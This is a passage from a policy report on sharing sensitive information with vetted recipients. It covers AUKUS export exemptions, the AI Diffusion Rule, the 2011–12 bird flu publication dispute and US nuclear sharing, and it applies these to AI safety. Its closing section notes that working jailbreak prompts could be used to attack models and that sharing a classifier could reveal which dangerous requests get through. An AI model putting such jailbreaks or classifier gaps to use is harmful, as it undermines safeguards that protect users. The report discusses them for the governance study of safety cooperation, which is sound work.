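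Johnson and colleagues estimated that about 80% of existing commercial defence trade by value could use the exemption. The State Department later checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that the excluded list would block about 18% of them. Although the first figure is based on value and the second on the number of requests, both suggest that the exemption covers most ordinary trade. The remaining items may still matter more to AUKUS than their share of trade implies.

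Each country has its own excluded list. According to the officials' slides, Australia's list mirrored the American and British ones, but the U.S. Department of State now says that the three will not match perfectly because national controls differ. A company may therefore have to check an item against more than one list. The department has promised to review its list every year for the first five years.

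### Enrolment, complaints and amendments

Around May 2025, Britain had 98 approved organisations and another 171 in process, while Australia had 344, according to Airforce Technology. Australia was ahead because it was transferring members of the older treaty scheme, which British companies had used less. The British government could not say how long applications took because it had not monitored processing times while setting up the system. By the end of 2025, the two countries together had more than 700 authorised users.

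Much less is known about how often they use the exemption. In one of the British examples Johnson and colleagues give, the Ministry of Defence let Australian personnel train on American-controlled equipment in Britain. Just identifying all the older equipment for a licence application would have taken months. In another, the ministry sent technical data to a company within a couple of days of its approval.

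British industry seems less satisfied. At a parliamentary hearing in September 2025, the MP Fred Thomas said companies were telling his committee, "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). This is a politician's summary of private conversations, so it does not show how common the complaint is. However, the American and Australian governments evidently thought companies were underusing the exemption. In February 2026 senior officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026).

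Companies had some reason to prefer licences. Under the exemption, a company decides for itself whether a transfer qualifies and may be penalised if it is wrong, whereas a licence gives it written permission. Licences were also fairly quick. For more than a year, the State Department expedited every application for Britain and Australia, and requests for items on the excluded list took 16.6 days on average. A company with only one drawing to send might well get a licence before its partner could join the authorised user list. By December 2025 the department was limiting the faster service to exports that cannot use an exemption, which makes joining the authorised user list more attractive.

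The December rule also widened the exemption. National government departments in Britain and Australia now qualify without appearing on the list. A second exemption covers some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces abroad. Britain made a similar change to its own licence in April 2026, according to GovDiff's *Open general licence (AUKUS nations)* (2024), a record of changes to a government web page.

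One commenter asked the State Department to include Canada in the new AUKUS framework, but the department replied that the law Congress had passed covered only Britain and Australia. Canada has its own older exemptions. However, a Canadian company cannot join the AUKUS list of authorised users, even if its security is good, because the list is open only to organisations from certain countries.

Commerce loosened its separate export rules for Britain and Australia in April 2024. According to the officials' slides, the change affected trade that had needed more than 1,800 licences, worth over $7.5 billion. But Commerce kept most of its controls on particular users and uses. One of the two legal grounds for the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was such a control, so the AUKUS changes did not protect British and Australian users from it.

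### The 18 favoured destinations

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The favoured destinations were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Most other countries faced caps on how many advanced chips they could import, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced much tighter restrictions.

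The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted companies in the favoured destinations, but only if their headquarters and any parent company were also in those destinations or the United States. It did not control weights that a developer had published for anyone to download.

Mayer Brown points out that the rule controlled weights and not the models. A tester in Warsaw could still have sent questions to an American model, but the developer would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Polish company.

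Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland and Switzerland also complained. Poland's exclusion was especially hard to explain by alliance membership, because Poland belongs to NATO and Ireland, which was on the list, does not. A Polish university could have needed a licence that an Irish one did not, even if the Polish university had better security.

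The rule did let data-centre companies apply individually for permission to import more chips, so although it started with countries, it still had to vet some organisations. AUKUS also started with countries, then vetted the organisations in them.

| | AUKUS authorised users | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the list names | Organisations in Britain and Australia | 18 destinations |
| Who decides | The applicant's government, then the State Department | The Commerce Department |
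| Can an organisation apply to join? | Yes, if it is in one of those two countries | No, but data-centre companies could seek separate approval |
| Who can read the list | People with a login to the State Department's website | Anyone |
| Main cost | Vetting hundreds of organisations | Offending allies and shutting out well-run organisations |
| Outcome | Final rule in December 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025 |

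### Repealed or only unenforced?

On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Commerce complained that the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review. Commerce also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The Harvard essay treats the rule as repealed, whereas Mayer Brown says the Trump administration adopted a "non-enforcement policy", which seems more accurate. A press release does not repeal a regulation, and Commerce said in May 2025 that it would publish a separate notice to formalise the repeal. Mayer Brown was still describing a policy of non-enforcement on 30 June 2026, so Commerce appears to have dropped the rule in practice without having formally repealed it by then.

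If the rule has not been formally rescinded, companies that export model weights are relying on Commerce's decision not to enforce it. Officials could reverse that decision more easily than they could write a new regulation.

Membership of Pax Silica did not get Britain or the group's other European members access to Anthropic's two models, because the licence requirement of June 2026 applied to foreign users regardless of country. Pax Silica is an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things needed for AI. Britain was one of the first to sign, and membership gave European governments another reason to think that Washington trusted them. But the group mainly deals with the supply of AI hardware rather than access to models.

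### Why lists go stale

An entry can become wrong even if officials vetted the organisation properly. Someone in another country may buy an authorised company and keep its name, staff and login. An institute may lose the few engineers who ran its secure computers, and the list would still show it as qualified.

New organisations have the opposite problem, since they are missing from lists they should be on. If a country opens a testing institute in March and the next review is in December, the institute must wait nine months to be listed, however good it is.

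A new government in the recipient's country may merge an institute into the police or pass a law that lets intelligence officers demand its files. A new government in the supplier's country may reverse its predecessor's policy, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. Institutes' names are also unreliable, since the British institute has changed its name once since it opened and the American one twice.

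A new model can make an entry on a qualifying list out of date even if the recipient hasn't changed. In June 2026 Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from its controls on Mythos 5, and about two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. A company whose security was good enough for one model may not be ready for a stronger one, so its eligibility may need review after each major release.

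### An illustrative sum

Suppose a hypothetical list contains 500 organisations, 10% of them (about 50) cease to qualify each year, and new members keep the total at 500. If organisations cease to qualify at an even rate and officials correct the whole list once a year, the number of wrong entries rises from zero just after a review to about 50 just before the next one. On average, about 25 entries, or one in 20, are wrong.

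If officials review the list every quarter, only 12 or 13 entries become inaccurate between reviews, and the average number of inaccurate entries at any time falls to about 6. This average is half the number of organisations, multiplied by the yearly rate of change and the time between reviews in years.

| Arrangement | Wrong entries on average | Full checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 25 | 500 |
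| Quarterly review | About 6 | 2,000 |
| Monthly review | About 2 | 6,000 |
| Annual review, if four in five organisations report changes at once | 5 | 500, plus about 40 reports |

If a full check takes two working days and an official works 200 days a year, annual review needs five people and quarterly review needs 20. Monthly review needs 60, but the extra 40 people remove only about four more wrong entries than quarterly review.

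The calculation assumes that every review catches every error, which is optimistic. If each annual review missed one wrong entry in five, the average would rise from 25 to about 38. The calculation also assumes that entries go wrong one at a time. A new law in one country could disqualify every organisation there at once, and the list would be badly wrong until somebody noticed, however often reviews were scheduled.

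### Remedies and their costs

An expiry date removes an organisation automatically unless it renews, so forgotten entries disappear. But with a one-year expiry date, an organisation that stops qualifying soon after renewal can keep its access for almost a year, which leaves roughly as many wrong entries as an annual review. Organisations that still qualify may also lose access because of late paperwork. A hospital, for example, could lose access to a defensive AI model during a cyberattack. If renewal took 120 days, as full Australian enrolment can, a company would have to start applying eight months after its last approval.

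Requiring organisations to report changes themselves takes the government very little work. In the illustrative sum, this gives a slightly better average than quarterly review for about a quarter of the work. An organisation usually knows about its own merger months before an official abroad would hear of it. But the worst recipients are the least likely to report. The Chinese company that Microsoft expelled in 2012 had broken its nondisclosure agreement, and a company willing to do that would probably also ignore a reporting duty. Whoever runs the list still needs to make some checks, and the penalty for not reporting has to be worse than losing access.

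With continuous vetting, software might compare the list every day with company registers, sanctions lists and reports of security breaches. It can detect a takeover within days, but people have to investigate the false alarms, and it can't easily detect that an institute's best security engineer has resigned. Finding a bad recipient quickly also has little benefit if partners don't check the list for days, which is a good reason to give the AUKUS companies a list their software can read.

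Access could also be open to anyone who meets a published standard, instead of only to those named on a list. The American side of AUKUS works roughly like this, since any registered and eligible exporter can use the exemption. A new organisation can qualify without waiting for a list to change, and one that stops meeting the standard loses its eligibility at once. The US Commerce Department has done something similar for some quantum computing and semiconductor technology. These items need a licence worldwide, but Johnson and colleagues say an exception may be available if Britain or Australia has its own controls on the same item.

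However, someone still has to decide whether a recipient meets the criteria. If the sender decides, 20 AI companies might each have to inspect the same institute in Tokyo and might reach different conclusions. The State Department refused to let AUKUS companies interpret parts of an international missile-control arrangement for themselves, because a mistake could lead to an unlicensed export. Companies may also be too cautious and refuse everyone outside a few well-known institutes.

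Criteria look more useful for deciding which models to control. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it, so developers know in advance which models need a licence. A rule based on those features could cover the next version of Mythos without a new letter.

For AI safety information, a short list of named organisations would probably work best with published criteria for joining, a duty to report changes and one-year expiry dates. If the expiry dates were spread over the year, officials running a list of 500 would check about 40 renewals a month and could focus on the organisations that had changed.

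## The 2011–2012 dispute over bird flu research

In December 2011 the US government promised qualified scientists around the world the details of two dangerous flu experiments before it had a way to choose those scientists or send them anything. The AUKUS governments, by contrast, vetted companies before letting them use the exemption. The US government dropped its plan about three months later, and journals published revised versions of both papers in full.

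### Two papers and a promise of access

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Most of them had caught it from birds. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to study whether it could ever spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Each team produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal Nature.

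Public health laboratories could use the results to watch for similar changes in wild viruses and perhaps get early warning of a pandemic, but someone who wanted to start one could use the same papers as instructions. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

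The board wanted some people to still have access to those details. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced that the government was setting up secure access for people "with a legitimate need", according to a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The compromise depended on this access system, which did not yet exist. The board's advice did not bind the journals, and their editors would not decide whether to cut the papers until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the missing parts, as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported.

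### What the system needed

*The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner et al., 2012) is a set of short comments in Nature in which experts disagreed about how such a system should work. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, wanted the World Health Organization (WHO) to run it because a WHO committee already oversaw all research on the smallpox virus. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, supported cutting details from the papers, but thought the directors of all the laboratories in the WHO's flu surveillance network should learn which genetic changes to look for once they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

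Yuen's proposal would have made the problem smaller. A surveillance laboratory can recognise a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one, so the methods could have stayed secret even from most legitimate recipients. The network also provided an existing list of those recipients.

| What the system needed | What these experts proposed | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A body to choose recipients | An international committee, ideally under the WHO | Governments would have to give it binding authority |
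| Criteria | Scientific qualifications, or running a laboratory in the WHO network | Security agencies might prefer to vet by citizenship |
| A secure channel | Reading on screen only, with a record of every reader | Laboratories would need the details for everyday work |
| A legal basis | Confidentiality agreements and legal safeguards for readers | Restricting access brought export controls into force |

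The most sensitive question was who would decide on access. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus did not object to the American recommendation itself, but they asked whether an American board would also decide which foreign scientists could read the papers. Most of the human deaths had occurred in Asia and the Middle East. Steinbruner warned that national security officials would discriminate against countries where terrorists had found refuge, including some where a natural pandemic was most likely to begin. A nationality test could therefore have excluded the laboratories with the most use for the information.

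The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a March 2013 report for American legislators, adds less obvious requirements. Someone had to store the restricted material and assess future researchers as well as current ones, and there had to be a penalty for passing details on, including in a later paper that built on them.

### The Geneva meeting

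The WHO invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to find a practical solution. They included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security.

The meeting concluded that shortened papers were "not viable" in this case, because laboratories needed the information urgently and nobody could quickly build a system to supply it. According to the WHO's report, the main difficulty was reaching varied and scattered groups while keeping the details confidential. National and international laws complicated this. Some participants also doubted that the cuts would hide much, because the teams had used well-known techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

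The WHO had another reason to worry about secrecy. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research. Both teams had obtained their virus samples through the WHO's network. A country that supplied samples but could not read the results might stop supplying them, which the Congressional Research Service thought might reduce the world's ability to prepare for a pandemic. These countries had already met a reciprocity test by supplying the samples.

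Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, pointed out in CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* that scientists were heavily involved in the meeting and that the WHO wanted to protect its virus-sharing agreement. Both would tend to push the group toward openness. CIDRAP also reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, was disappointed that the meeting had rejected shortened papers. But US officials soon ran into similar legal trouble themselves.

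### Why sharing with a few was harder than publishing

Export controls normally exempt basic research. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that researchers lose the exemption once they agree to limit access to their results, for whatever reason.

Both teams had reluctantly accepted the board's advice not to publish their work in full, so American and Dutch export controls began to apply. If Kawaoka's team had published everything, a laboratory in Vietnam could have read the paper without permission. Now the team might need a licence to send that laboratory the withheld details. Under the deemed-export rule, an American university might also need one before showing them to its own foreign staff.

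The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. Foreign experts could take part only after the organisers obtained special licences from both governments, and had to hand back the paper copies they read. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told the broadcaster that officials had originally led the board to expect a way of sharing details with people who had a need to know. Officials now said that legal and security obstacles made this impossible.

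The board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also saw more benefit for surveillance than before, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding health information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still help someone do harm soon, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of it.

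GBH described the failure of the access plan as a big reason for the reversal, though the published findings do not list it as one. With selective access ruled out, any member who preferred it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The vote therefore doesn't show that 12 members preferred full publication to giving the details to a vetted group. All 18 members, including the dissenters, agreed that the country critically needed a way to share such information selectively.

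### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, but Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to Science. The Dutch government considered submitting it an export and required a licence. Fouchier said officials wanted to act before he submitted the paper because, once Science had it, the American constitution would protect the journal's right to publish.

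Fouchier and the Dutch government disagreed over whether the EU's exemption for basic scientific research covered his work. Fouchier said it did, and vowed that his team would "never apply" for a permit to publish in a journal, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. A Dutch official replied that a detailed analysis of the law had convinced the government otherwise. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics and security, later noted that Fouchier had been inconsistent, sometimes describing the work as aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines.

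Fouchier eventually applied for the export licence under protest. He risked up to six years in prison if he published without permission, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in late April, New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported on 2 May. Kawaoka's paper was out by then, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

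Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence. Fouchier argued that the decision could have effects well beyond the Netherlands because the rule came from an EU regulation. In CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, he estimated that hundreds of papers a year on the pathogens listed in the regulation would need licences. He pointed out that the list did not include H7N9, another bird flu virus, so the ruling would not cover similar research on it.

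On 15 July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the lower court's decision on procedural grounds. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had received its licence, so it had nothing to appeal against and the lower court should not have heard the case. They did not decide whether the work was basic research. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyers generally assumed they still needed to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying.

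The export licence was poorly suited to selecting readers. Export officials normally consider a particular buyer in a particular country, but Fouchier was sending his paper to a journal that would publish it worldwide. Officials could delay or forbid publication, but a licence to publish could not restrict the details to surveillance laboratories.

### Impossible, or only unprepared?

The episode can be read as showing that selective access cannot work once researchers are dispersed. The group to reach was large and scattered. People in at least 15 countries had caught H5N1, and six European groups were among those able to do this kind of research, according to *Laboratory created A H5N1 viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012), a risk assessment by the EU's disease agency, ECDC. Scientists also talk to each other before they publish. Fouchier announced his main result at a conference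 in Malta in September 2011, months before the board recommended withholding anything.

But the authorities did share the full papers with selected foreigners twice, at the Geneva meeting and at the board's March meeting. This shows that a small group from many countries can read restricted research under supervision. Supplying working laboratories is much harder, because their staff would have to keep the details and compare them with new samples for years. The claim that experts could fill in the gaps supports this reading less than it first appears to, because if it were true, the cuts would have failed even if every flu researcher had worked in the same city.

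The alternative reading is that the plan failed because nobody had prepared for it. Steinbruner was already frustrated in December 2011 that no mechanism existed. NIH promised access before it had a system, while two finished papers waited at the journals. The WHO's report fits this reading well, since it judged that a system was not feasible in the very short term but might be useful for other research later, if countries could agree on security, access, governance and liability.

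Preparation could have produced a list of laboratories, a secure website and a standard confidentiality agreement. The United States already checked scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service saw those checks as a possible model. But the American government could not have rewritten Dutch export law or made other countries accept its choice of recipients. The lack of preparation seems the better explanation for what happened in 2012, but fixing it would have required many governments to agree. Dispersal across countries made the plan difficult mainly because each country had its own laws and its own view of who should decide.

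### What governments built afterwards

In March 2013, a year after the board had urged the government to quickly build a system for sharing such research selectively, the United States still had no working one. The health department had rejected the idea as infeasible for the two flu papers. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, but it was unclear whether policymakers wanted to spend it. Publication of the papers had also removed the immediate pressure to act.

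The government focused on identifying risky research earlier. Under a policy announced in late March 2012, agencies had to review the projects they funded on certain pathogens and plan how to reduce the risks. NIH reviewed 785 projects and found ten of concern, seven of them on influenza. An agency could ask the researchers to cut details from a paper, classify the work or stop funding it. The policy gave officials more warning but did not solve the legal problem, because research loses its exemption from export controls if the government requires a security review before publication.

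The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult about such risks throughout a project. The Dutch government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

Science's editors supported an international system for giving sensitive results to people who needed them. But Nature's editors decided that they would no longer consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting it to selected readers, so even a working government system might not have covered the next paper sent to them.

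## Nuclear information shared with allies and rivals

In the bird flu dispute, American officials could only advise the journals to hold back details. They have more power over information about nuclear weapon design, because US law automatically makes it secret. The US government may share design secrets with an ally only if the ally has already made substantial progress on its own bomb. It has also tried to help its rivals, the Soviet Union, Russia and China, protect their weapons against theft and accidents.

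### Secret from the start

Restricted Data is the American legal category for information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, produce the nuclear material for them, or get energy from that material. It is classified automatically. Other information becomes classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it and an authorised official decides that disclosing it could damage national security.

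If a physics student with no government connections works out how to make a warhead smaller, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, under the government's reading of the law. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The courts have barely tested this reading. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

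The U.S. Code's section on security restrictions requires contractors to keep nuclear information classed as Restricted Data from each employee until investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The Code's *Policy of Commission* forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except under a special section of the law, so an ordinary security-of-information agreement is not enough. Officials can move data about the military use of nuclear weapons into the ordinary classified system, but under *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, that data can still go abroad only under a nuclear cooperation agreement.

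No such category exists for AI information. If one did, the California company's pathogen flaw would be secret even before anyone told the government about it, and many of the company's foreign engineers might lose the right to read their own results. The category would also be hard to define, because any customer can discover a jailbreak by typing the right sentence, whereas few people outside government could produce a new warhead design.

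### Britain's changing eligibility

Britain and the United States agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to work on the atomic bomb together. Each promised not to give information about it to third parties without the other's consent, which is a form of originator control. British scientists then worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, even though Britain had helped to build the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec agreement, because it was secret. In 1950 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from its team at Los Alamos, for passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. British officials had vouched for him, so his arrest made it harder to restore cooperation.

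Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress had loosened the law slightly in 1954, allowing the Pentagon to tell allies enough to plan and train for nuclear war, but the law still prohibited sharing important design information about a weapon's nuclear components. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 made the US government more willing to pool knowledge with an ally. On 2 July 1958, amendments removed the prohibition and created a separate power to exchange design information. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it is still in force.

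### The "substantial progress" test

Under the 1958 amendments, the president may authorise an exchange of weapon information with a country only if the information is necessary to improve that country's ability to design or build weapons. The U.S. Code also requires the country to have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The congressional committee that handled the bill explained that the ally needed its own laboratories, factories and test site, and the ability to make several kinds of weapon, and that theoretical knowledge and a few tests would not be enough.

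To qualify, a country must not only have made progress but also be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, and the president must find that sharing would help American security without unreasonable risk. France tested its first bomb in 1960, but the United States did not give it the access that Britain had.

The main argument for the test is that a capable recipient learns less that is new. By 1958 Britain could already build a hydrogen bomb, so an American design might save it time and money but would not create another nuclear power, whereas the same design could have made Belgium one. A country with its own weapons programme also has discoveries to offer in return and some practice in keeping nuclear secrets.

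The test has the drawback of rewarding a country for having built the weapon. British ministers hoped that their hydrogen bomb would persuade Washington to resume cooperation, and it helped. The test would give a government already considering a bomb one more reason to build it, though it seems unlikely that any country would build one only to meet the test, since a weapons programme costs far more than American advice would save.

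A similar test for AI, if based only on progress, would favour China, which has several advanced developers, over Britain, which has no large one but whose UK AISI has some of the most experienced testers. The nuclear law avoids this problem by also requiring a contribution to mutual defence. An AI rule with both requirements could admit Britain only if it counted skill at testing models as progress. That would at least encourage governments to build testing institutes rather than more frontier models.

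The test is also poorly suited to safety information, because a country with a new and crude arsenal has the most to learn about preventing accidents. In October 1994 Congress allowed the president to share Restricted Data needed to control and account for weapons and nuclear material, or to verify a treaty. The recipient need not have made substantial progress or contribute to mutual defence, but the president must find that sharing serves the security of both countries and does not create an unreasonable risk. A rival could qualify, although it would still need a formal cooperation agreement.

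### What the Soviet Union learned about weapon locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Some early versions were little more than combination locks. In later ones, the lock is part of the weapon's electronics and can disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. A related device keeps a warhead from arming until its sensors detect the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

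The United States began fitting these locks on its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war as easily as an American one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the reasoning as making a competitor safer to ensure one's own safety.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference. The speech let Soviet officials learn that such locks existed, what they did and why the Americans wanted them. The economist Thomas Schelling later said that a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes once someone had the concept.

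The United States withheld the circuits, the codes and how the lock connected to the warhead. These details might have helped someone defeat an American lock or work out how American warheads were built. Soviet engineers did not need them because they could design a lock to fit their own weapons.

### Working with Russian laboratories

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving Russia with a huge arsenal and little money to guard it. American weapons laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security, under which their scientists worked together until 2005.

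One project helped Russia build an automated system to track the location and condition of its weapons. The system connected directly to the warheads, so the Americans could not easily discuss it without touching on weapon design. Their partial solution was to tell the Russians when an approach would not work, without describing what the United States had done instead. Such hints are useful only to someone who already understands the problem, and the scientists knew one another well enough to interpret them.

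Another project sought a way to check that Russia had dismantled a warhead. An inspector could measure the radiation from a container of plutonium, but a full measurement would reveal details of the plutonium's composition that Russian law protected. In 2000 scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a device called an information barrier. It took the measurement behind shielding and displayed only yes-or-no answers to agreed questions, such as whether the plutonium was weapons grade. Participants considered it workable, but relations worsened and no agreement used it.

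### Why the Chinese exchange ended

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Chinese specialists asked for help with weapon locks in the early 1980s. They asked Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, when he visited their nuclear test site as a private citizen. The US Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reason is puzzling because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state.

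Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and visited China's main weapons laboratory in 1994. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads relied more on careful handling than on safe design. It appeared, for example, that an accidental explosion at a single point in a warhead's conventional explosives might set off a nuclear blast.

Hecker proposed starting with scientific research, defence conversion, nuclear materials control and weapon safety. The US government approved a much narrower programme, limited at first to non-proliferation and protecting nuclear material. A committee from six agencies supervised it. The Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese participants and decided which parts of the US laboratories they could enter.

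China was cautious too. The institute believed to run its nuclear test site turned down a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests from ground vibrations, because the results might have let the Americans calculate the power of past Chinese explosions. The programme's largest achievement was a week-long demonstration of alarms, cameras and accounting systems for nuclear material, held near Beijing in 1998.

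A US House committee led by Christopher Cox then concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. In early 1999, press reports of its findings caused a political uproar. American officials discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, which probably sped up its weapons work. The exchange programme was an unlikely source, because the evidence of the theft came from a Chinese informant in 1995 and the programme held its first workshops in 1996. This timing does not rule out a leak during the informal visits that began in 1978. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, says that nobody has ever proved the accusations about the laboratory, but he has an obvious interest in the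 matter. The Jeremiah panel, which had no such stake, advised the government to assess the possible benefits of laboratory contacts before giving them up.

Restarting the exchange proved hard. In 2004 a Chinese general asked for a letter from the US Energy Department stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general would not drop his condition. The Cox committee's claims had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose own families wondered whether their achievements were stolen.

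Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes later resumed, and the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI helped hold unofficial expert talks at the centre in July 2026.

### Simple ideas and complex techniques

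The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied why the United States shared some nuclear safety technology with rivals and withheld the rest. He distinguishes simple ideas, which a government can explain in a speech and the recipient's engineers can then implement, from complex techniques, which depend on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. To share a complex technique, experts from both sides have to work closely together, and the more they explain, the more they may reveal about their own weapons. Ding argues that sharing complex techniques therefore works best between scientists who already know one another.

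| Case | What the recipient needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | The United States described it publicly |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Help with systems connected to warheads | Scientists who knew one another worked on them together |
| China, early 1990s | Help with older weapon locks | The United States refused |
| China, 1996–98 | Ways to guard and count nuclear material | The two sides held workshops and a demonstration |

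The Soviet and Russian cases fit this argument well, but the refusal to help China in the early 1990s fits less well. According to Ding, American officials were unsure how to explain modern locks without revealing too much, and the two countries' scientists lacked the shared experience that might have helped. That would explain a refusal to discuss modern locks, but the Chinese reportedly asked about older ones, which were relatively simple, had probably gone out of American service, and should have been fairly safe to describe. Politics seems a better explanation for withholding information about those. The Chinese government had violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and no American official wanted to be responsible for helping its nuclear forces.

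The risk of sharing a technique also depends on the recipient's skill. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, and China about 45. Hecker says that the Americans worked with Russian scientists as peers, whereas China clearly had more to learn. The "substantial progress" test rests on the same reasoning, which implies that safety help is riskiest to give to the country that needs it most.

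Hecker also thinks that China cared less about particular weapon secrets than about how American laboratories recruited, trained and organised their scientists. If so, years of contact could teach a rival something valuable without anyone disclosing a classified fact. The contact also taught the Americans a lot. China admitted five visitors to its test site in 1990, even though three of them worked in or with American intelligence.

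### Does the distinction hold for AI?

| AI safety method | Can a short message convey it? | What else a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights | Yes | Very little |
| Training a model on people's preferences between its answers | The basic idea, yes | A more useful model |
| Testing for a flaw with working jailbreak prompts | Yes | A way to attack other models |
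| Blocking dangerous requests with a classifier | The idea, but not a well-tuned system | Clues to what the classifier misses |

Ding's distinction applies well to the two-person rule and the classifier. An American company could tell a Chinese company that both are worth having, much as McNaughton described the locks. Helping the Chinese company build a good classifier would take longer and might show its engineers which dangerous requests still get through.

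It works badly for the other two methods because the danger lies in the idea or the text itself. Some AI safety methods also make the model better, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give preference training as an example. A jailbreak is riskier to share because it can fit in an email and needs no explanation. Before sharing an AI safety method, a company therefore has to consider both what a rival could do with it and how much contact explaining it would take.

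Complex AI methods can also be easier to share than nuclear ones, because software can contain much of the practical knowledge that nuclear engineers had to pass on in person. For example, UK AISI gives away its testing software, and a laboratory in Beijing can run it without meeting the institute's staff. However, recipients can also study the code for weaknesses.

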